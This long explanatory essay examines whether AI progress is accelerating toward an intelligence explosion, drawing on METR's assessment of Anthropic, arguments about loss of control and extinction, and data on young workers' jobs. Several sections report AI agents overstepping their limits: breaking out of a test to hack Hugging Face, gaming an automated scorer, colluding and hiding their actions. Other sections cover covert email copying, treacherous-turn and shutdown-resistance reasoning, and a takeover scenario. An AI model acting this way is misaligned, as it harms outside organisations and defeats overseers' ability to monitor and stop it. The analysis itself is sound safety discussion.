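Anthropic's developers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. The company called the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. By October, staff who used the best internal model estimated the gain at around twelvefold in informal Slack polls.

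Thomas Kwa has tried to work out what the extra code implies for research as a whole. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning experiments, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or developers may now write a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. In the latter case, useful research could have increased much less than the amount of code.

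People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and METR published newer data on developers in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less, though both results were consistent with no effect. Many developers did not submit tasks that they were unwilling to do without AI, so the newer data probably leave out some of the work where AI helps most. It also becomes harder to recruit people willing to work without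 AI as AI becomes more useful.

A controlled experiment comparing AI researchers working with and without AI would reveal much more than any poll. The Decoder reports that METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. It still would not fully measure how much AI speeds up research, because people who work twice as fast do not double the pace of a laboratory that is short of computing power.

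### Models that learn from their own output

A more direct form of self-improvement is to train a model on text that it or an earlier model has produced. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on. The models got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

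These models had no way to tell good output from bad, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when errors are copied along with good output. If a program can check a model's answers, the model can learn from only the correct ones. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement was stronger where the checks were better. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable kind of check, and a model's opinion of its own work is the least reliable.

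Without an outside check, language models asked to correct their own reasoning mostly fail and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revision improved fluency and style more than accuracy. Some models that are trained on rewards they give themselves learn to get high scores for answers that don't merit them. Developers have responded by tying self-improvement to outside signals again, such as the results of running code or looking up facts.

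The mixed results of AI in research may reflect how easily different kinds of work can be tested. A chip layout or a faster training program is easy to test, so AI can improve it repeatedly without human help. Whether a research question was worth asking is much harder to test, and a model that trained itself on its own ratings of such questions could go wrong without anybody noticing.

### Whether AI progress is speeding up

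In the spring of 2026 it was still unclear whether AI progress had sped up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview looked better than the trend, but it was a single model, and Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of computing power.

Anthropic's estimates rose over the following months. In a public report that August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic's central estimate was only slightly under twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but still found no sustained doubling due to AI.

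The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and included three models that the company had finished training between July and October but not released. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

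This result depends heavily on the unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models rule out the reading that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The released models alone would leave that reading open.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought these could not explain why it had lasted so long, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the twelvefold gains in the Slack polls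 as very weak evidence.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that some of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that removing it makes the work harder to check. He defended the decision, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

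METR's record suggests that it was not simply repeating Anthropic's view. In May, METR had found that the company did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's warning threshold.

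Naam offers two other explanations for the faster progress. The first is that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals, which is usually easier than leading. This explanation fits the internal models less well, because they are better than anything released. The second comes from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out only training compute as an explanation, so extra computing power for experiments could still account for part of the acceleration. The baseline is also a weakness, because METR thinks growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

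The doubling is therefore plausible but not established, and AI may have caused only part of it. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This would help to explain how Anthropic could deny that AI had doubled the pace of progress while METR found that the pace had roughly doubled.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

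### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main question is whether it does compound. A single doubling of the pace is not enough evidence to tell, because an explosion in the growth equation requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising.

METR's estimate compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it, so it cannot show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second period. METR did find that AI's contribution had grown over time, which is what a feedback loop would produce. It also saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

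The time between models is another clue, because generation time is so important in Ord's theorem. Shivam cites release dates showing that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to reach its next leading model and 73 to reach the one after that. Each gap was about two-fifths of the one before. If the pattern had continued, the next two gaps would have been about 30 and 12 days, but the average in 2026 was roughly 60.

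Release dates are only a rough guide to generation time, because companies can hold models back or give a minor update a new version number. But the gaps between releases look more like Ord's phase of rapid growth at a minimum generation time than the approach to a finite-time singularity.

These measurements make it possible to test a sceptical claim from the end of 2025. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that sixty years after Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He said that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, that people had devised every major new design, and that progress had at no point begun to accelerate. He also calculated that annual spending on AI research had risen from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a standard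 knowledge test, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

The test scores are poor evidence of diminishing returns, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent and gains have to shrink as models get close to it. Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is not strong evidence against Good's argument either, because the argument begins with a machine that can design better machines. For nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research, so only the last few years are much of a test.

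El Louadi's claim that progress had not accelerated has held up worst. If METR is right, Anthropic's models began to improve faster in October 2025, the month before he finished his article. He could not have known this, since the evidence came from later models and private data. He is still right that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement without people in charge. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their progress still came mainly from people working with AI, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

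## Loss of control and human extinction

Critics who think the singularity may end in disaster mostly fear a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems. Extinction is the worst result they foresee, though people could lose control of AI and survive. For either to happen, AI would only have to become much more capable than the people trying to control it. Its growth would not have to become infinite, or even keep accelerating.

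### Good's proviso and Vinge's prisoner

Good's proviso, that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, is circular. People could trust the machine's advice about control only if the machine were already docile. They would also struggle to check the advice, because the machine would be better at this kind of reasoning.

Vinge quoted the proviso in 1993 and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them, physically or with built-in rules, and examining their results. Vinge argued that neither kind of confinement would work.

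Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within a few of the prisoner's years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This argument assumes that the machine would try to get out and that its masters would act on advice they did not fully understand. The second assumption is plausible, since people would have little reason to build a superhuman adviser and then ignore it.

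Vinge objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This might not happen if every developer had to follow the same rules, but he did not expect governments to hold back a technology that gave them an advantage.

Vinge called physical extinction "one possibility" and thought it might not be the scariest. He compared our prospects to the ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds might use minds equivalent to ours as components, some only to process signals. He mentioned a rule of Good's that would prevent this: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." But he admitted that it is hard to say what the superiors would gain by following it.

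### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought such fears to a wide audience with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired*. He wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and expected robotics to produce machines as intelligent as people. He worried most that all three could create things that copy themselves, because an engineered virus or a self-copying machine, unlike a bomb, can multiply after its release.

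Joy also thought that many more people would be able to cause such a disaster, because the new technologies might require little more than knowledge. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, so only governments have been able to build them.

His answer was relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop seeking some kinds of knowledge. As precedents, he pointed to the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical ones. He also wanted inspections and an oath for scientists to refuse harmful work.

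The main reply was that relinquishment would sacrifice too many benefits and fail anyway. Kurzweil asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling new treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on advanced AI would almost certainly be ineffective, because the same research has both harmless and dangerous uses and is easy to hide. He preferred to speed up work on friendly AI so that it would arrive before other kinds.

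McGinnis's point about hiding has since weakened. Training a leading AI model takes so many chips and so much energy that inspectors could probably find the training sites, at least until training becomes much cheaper. In this respect, AI has turned out more like nuclear weapons than like the cheap technologies Joy feared. Some politicians now propose a form of relinquishment. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

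### Goals that differ from ours

Neither Vinge nor Joy explained in detail why a superintelligence would harm people. Bostrom did so in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a more pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has four links:

1. People build a superintelligence whose goals differ from theirs.
2. Whatever its goals are, resources and its own survival help it to achieve them.
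3. It is so much more capable than people that they cannot stop it.
4. People get no second attempt.

Bostrom supports the claim about goals with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips even if it understood that people do not want this, because understanding human values would not make it share them.

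The thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it very probably would, because of how AI is made. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left the most descendants, yet people now use contraception.

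Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that people with such fears confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. He argues that humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers need not build it into machines. He says they can give machines other drives and include safeguards among their objectives.

LeCun is right that intelligence does not bring a desire for power with it, and Bostrom's thesis implies the same. The two men disagree about whether a machine can reliably be given the objectives its designers intend. One recent case suggests that it cannot yet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the cause was safety training meant to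 prevent this kind of behaviour by helping models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Riemer and Peter make a different objection in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that current systems hold no goals of their own, because people supply the goal and the surrounding software has to feed it back into the model at every step. This is a fair description of how agents work, but where the goal is stored makes little difference to the people affected by an agent's actions.

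### The usefulness of resources and survival

A machine can have a reason to protect itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom extends this reasoning to acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping the same goal. These are useful for almost any purpose, so machines with very different goals might behave in similar ways.

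Extinction could then follow without any hostility. In a CNN analysis that Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;* summarises, Soares describes a system that needs more computing power for its goal and has no reason to protect people. It might make the world uninhabitable for us, much as people destroy anthills when they build a road.

However, a machine need not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether it does depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist people who intervene. Seizing resources also takes effort and carries risks. For a robot that only has to fetch one cup of coffee, letting people switch it off occasionally may be less trouble than fighting them.

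Bostrom's reasoning is stronger for a system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long period, because such a system has more time to benefit from extra resources and more to lose if it stops. Running a company and doing scientific research are goals of this kind, and AI companies are trying to automate both.

### A decisive advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a system to take over the world. He also warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and turns on them only once it is strong enough to succeed. Good behaviour in tests would therefore not prove that the machine was safe.

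For Soares, the turning point would come when AI could build its own infrastructure, including factories, power systems and new machines. He says robots that can build the means of making more robots would amount to a new mechanical form of life. Until then, an AI that killed everybody would lose the people who keep its power stations running.

Sceptics ask how a computer program would defeat humanity, and the most common answer is a biological weapon. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in computer science and microbiology, compares making one to building Lego without instructions, since the pieces do not assemble themselves. The work requires great precision and special conditions, and strict controls already apply to laboratories, materials and supply chains. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, thinks that a system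 much more capable than today's could manipulate people into doing the experiments for it.

Nuclear weapons seem even harder to reach. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, points out that nuclear systems are largely isolated from the internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, required physical access through a USB stick. Herbert Lin, a security expert at Stanford, thinks the real danger is still the weapons and the people who decide whether to use them. Robots that could build more robots without help also remain far beyond current technology.

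These are good reasons to doubt that current AI could kill everybody. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could, since it would by definition be better at biology and persuasion than the experts who give them. But Yudkowsky and Soares cannot simply answer that a superintelligence would find a way, because no evidence could count against that claim. The physical obstacles suggest that an attack would take time to prepare, so people would have a chance to notice it.

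### No second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this approach would not work for superintelligence. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If they fail then, nobody would be able to correct the mistake. Engineers also cannot bring back a space probe for repairs after launch, but a failure with superintelligence would put everyone's life at risk.

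This problem is more serious the more the first dangerous system differs from the systems developers have tested. If AI improves in small steps, a method that works on one model will probably work on the next, and minor failures will give warning of major ones. If it improves in large jumps, much less of that experience will carry over.

Marcus answers that people can simply switch AI off. According to The Week, he told readers of his newsletter that people do not do so "mainly because of greed". But this weakens his point, because if greed keeps people from switching AI off today, it may also do so when the danger is greater.

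Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to take off gradually and developers to make it safe. In September 2026, however, he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was about to join the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit.

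### What speed adds

None of the four links requires an intelligence explosion. AI that improved slowly could also acquire bad goals and eventually become too powerful to stop. Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might make AI much more dangerous:

- It would probably speed up the development of AI more than safety research, deliberation within companies, or society's ability to understand and respond.
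- A single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors.
- Each new model would be a larger jump, so society could not learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.
- The leading AI system would be further ahead of a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

Faster AI progress would widen the leader's margin in capability. Suppose a rival is three months behind and progress becomes ten times faster for both. The rival is still three months behind, but that gap now represents two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

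AI could also speed up safety work, but whether it would do so equally depends on the field. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggest that computer security might keep pace because attack and defence are both largely digital. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

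Ord thinks dangers like these could justify anything from careful monitoring to limits on monthly capability growth, compulsory pauses, or bans on certain forms of self-improvement. A limit on monthly growth would help with several of these dangers at once, since it would make each jump in capability smaller and leave more time between jumps.

### Warnings from researchers and company leaders

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed the warning. Both help to run companies that are trying to automate AI research.

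The paper describes three risks from an intelligence explosion. AI could develop faster than society can steer or adapt to it, people could lose oversight and control of AI, and whoever controls AI could escape the usual checks on power. As people do less of the research, they would have fewer chances to spot problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. They might ask AI systems to oversee other AI systems, but nobody knows how to make this reliable. An AI with bad goals might then "poison" the development of its successors or escape its test environment. In the most extreme case the paper describes, humanity could become marginal or extinct.

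They also calculate that there might be little time. If AI did all AI research, estimated returns to research held up and nothing else became a bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates are rough, and for two of the three fields of AI research they are based on, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down.

The paper acknowledges other uncertainties too. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Even a general superintelligence might have to wait for experiments, materials and permits. The paper makes a good case that automated research would weaken human oversight. Its argument that extinction could follow is much less developed, because it relies mostly on other work to explain how a loss of control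 would lead to extinction.

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a post on X that "superintelligence is arriving," as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He opposed any "handover" of society to AI. Unlike Vinge, he rejected the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and called it lazy.

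Wang's forecast depends on his claim that AI is now intelligent enough and lacks only specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he thought the clearest sign of this was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November after working with Claude, and independent mathematicians reportedly considered it almost certainly valid. But AI does best at work that is easy to check, as proofs are, so even a correct proof is weak evidence that AI will soon surpass people in every field. The need for experiments may also hold AI back for longer than Wang implies.

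Common Dreams also reports reactions to Wang's post. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or asked the government to intervene. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger came from the people who control the software. Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months.

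### The steps that extinction requires

A disaster can be enormous without killing everybody. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate three outcomes that warnings about AI often run together:

- In human extinction, nobody is left alive.
- In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, people may survive but can never rebuild a viable future.
- In permanent disempowerment, people may even be prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over the future and cannot get it back.

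Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain of events for a sudden catastrophe. An AI system does something dangerous, and the action has serious effects in the real world, which spread widely. Attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why none of them would survive.

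This chain of steps is a useful test for the argument of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, who concentrate on why a superintelligence would act against us and why we could not stop it. If they are right on both points, the remaining steps may offer little protection. A system that plans against people could attack several safeguards at once, and one that wanted the planet's resources would not leave survivors alone to rebuild. The chain is a better guide to accidents and human misuse, where nothing is trying to make every safeguard fail.

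Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being conscious, hostile or better than people at everything. They also warn that blocking one path to disaster may leave others open. They describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). The two quantities have no common unit, so the formula cannot yield a number. A growing gap also doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have started with a large margin.

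### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

Some evidence now exists for the early steps in such a chain. The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. They also got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

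California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the lawsuit describes about 700 agents, 17,600 hostile actions and an attack lasting two and a half days. Hugging Face's security staff spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. The break-in ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its systems until 19 July. Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

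OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had already found a way to get the answers to their test, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had done it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and in about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their actions.

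The investigation had serious limits. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the model that was largely responsible for starting the attack. OpenAI asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, and it had failed to keep about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. The researchers could establish much of what the agents had done, but they could not rule out that the agents had made other, more successful attempts to hide their actions.

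Other cases soon came to light. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta escaped test environments and reached outside organisations' systems. In a separate study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover them until months after they happened.

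Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged, in an internal investigation, at least 80 cases in which agents had exceeded their limits. According to Inc. Russia, he also claims that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, some of which exposed employees' personal data. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It says it has strengthened its monitoring and that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that all major developers face.

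### Early loss of control or poor security

Russell calls the events of 2026 "significant loss of control events". Riemer and Peter disagree with him about the attack on Hugging Face, which they attribute, in their University of Sydney article, to a "gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI. The models looked for security loopholes while solving a test, and the test environment itself had one. Riemer and Peter argue that people who describe an agent as "going rogue" blame the technology and excuse the company's engineering.

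Much of the record supports them. OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, lost some of the evidence and took months to find two incidents that it rated critical. A better-run company would probably have prevented some of this and found the rest sooner.

A security hole explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them worked together on an attack that nobody had asked for, or why some disguised their actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the agents were in some sense only following OpenAI's instruction to solve the task, but still treats them as a misaligned AI going rogue, meaning one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

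Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 471* that the scariest part was that the agents communicated and made sacrifices for one another. He said it had greatly increased his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines.

The two readings are compatible, because one concerns who was responsible and the other how the agents behaved. In September a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time, but not in the lasting sense that would matter for human survival, because it was able to stop them once it found out. The delay also exposes a gap in Marcus's answer, because people have to notice an attack before they can switch it off.

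### From current agents to superintelligence

The incidents are poor evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Many occurred in hacking tests, where developers had asked the agents to break into computer systems. The British figure of 10 in 122 is therefore a failure rate for one set of tests, not for AI agents in ordinary use. The 80 cases in the California lawsuit cannot be converted into a rate, because the reports do not give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

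The agents were also only trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted power for its own sake. Several volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable system will protect its own survival. Bostrom could reply that these sacrifices served the agents' shared goal, and that survival is useful only when it helps achieve a goal. Even so, the case supports his prediction about acquiring resources better than the one about self-preservation.

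Riemer and Peter point out that the attack also involved no self-improvement, since it left the model unchanged. Its success against weak defences doesn't show that strong ones would fail, but it counts against Drexler's hope that confinement would be enough. If a leading company cannot reliably confine today's agents, it has little reason to expect to confine more capable ones.

Cotra was much more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the test-cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that within six months agents could probably set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of AI development. If governments and armies had come to depend on the same systems, the agents could seize power outright.

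Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement. In the chain Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the July attack got as far as real-world effects at a few companies but did not spread through society, and intervention eventually worked. Cotra was instead judging how much the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness had grown in half a year. She also feared the attack might be the last clear warning, because the agents had mostly tried to fool an automated scorer and later ones might try to fool people. If she is right, a long period without incidents would not be good evidence that agents had become safe.

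## Concentrated power, war and the loss of human work and influence

AI could do enormous harm even while doing exactly what its owners want. In 1993 Vinge named four such harms: lasting unemployment, an elite with enhanced minds, governments that no longer need citizens, and human-like minds that serve as components of larger ones. Better methods of controlling AI would therefore not prevent these harms, and could make some of them easier to inflict.

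### Lasting unemployment

Vinge expected machines to take over "higher and higher level jobs" until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Long before him, people had wrongly predicted that machines would cause mass unemployment. Machines destroyed jobs but also made goods cheaper, so people spent the savings on other things and workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that people stayed employed and wages rose after earlier waves of technology because humans can do many kinds of work.

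Unemployment would last only if machines could do the new jobs too. The cost of a machine would then limit what anybody could earn. If an AI system could do a bookkeeper's work for 500 dollars a year, no employer would pay a person much more than that to do it. People might still find work, but it would not pay enough to live on. In Nordhaus's simulation of an economic singularity, by contrast, wages soar because machines never become perfect substitutes for workers. Wages would therefore depend largely on whether any valuable work remains that machines cannot do, or that customers want a person to do.

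This harm could occur without a singularity. AI would only have to do most jobs as well as ordinary people and at lower cost, even if it never improved further.

### Young workers in 2026

If AI has begun to replace people, the effect should appear first in jobs where it can already do much of the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect in the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

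Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

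Brynjolfsson now worries about a labour market that is "quietly closing the on-ramp" for people starting their careers, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. The pattern partly fits Vinge's prediction, since the least experienced workers lose out first. It could also harm firms later, because they rely on beginners becoming experts.

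Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, put most of the blame on working from home. Managers find it harder to supervise beginners at a distance, and beginners learn more slowly, so firms prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so researchers who look only at AI may mistake the effect of working from home for an effect of AI.

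To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They compared occupations that differ in exposure by two standard deviations, a large difference. Considered separately, AI and remote work each predicted a fall of four to five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they were considered together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* adds that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT existed.

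Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, partly with data provided by Lambert and Schindler, and the gap remained. Remote work does not obviously explain why the gap kept widening into 2026, or why it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. But accounting for education shrinks the gap, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the study's sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

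The two studies also measure different things, since one measures the mix of new hires up to 2025 and the other the number of employees up to mid-2026. Remote work may have caused most of the early decline, and AI may have caused more of the recent one. Lambert and Schindler themselves do not rule out strong effects of AI on work.

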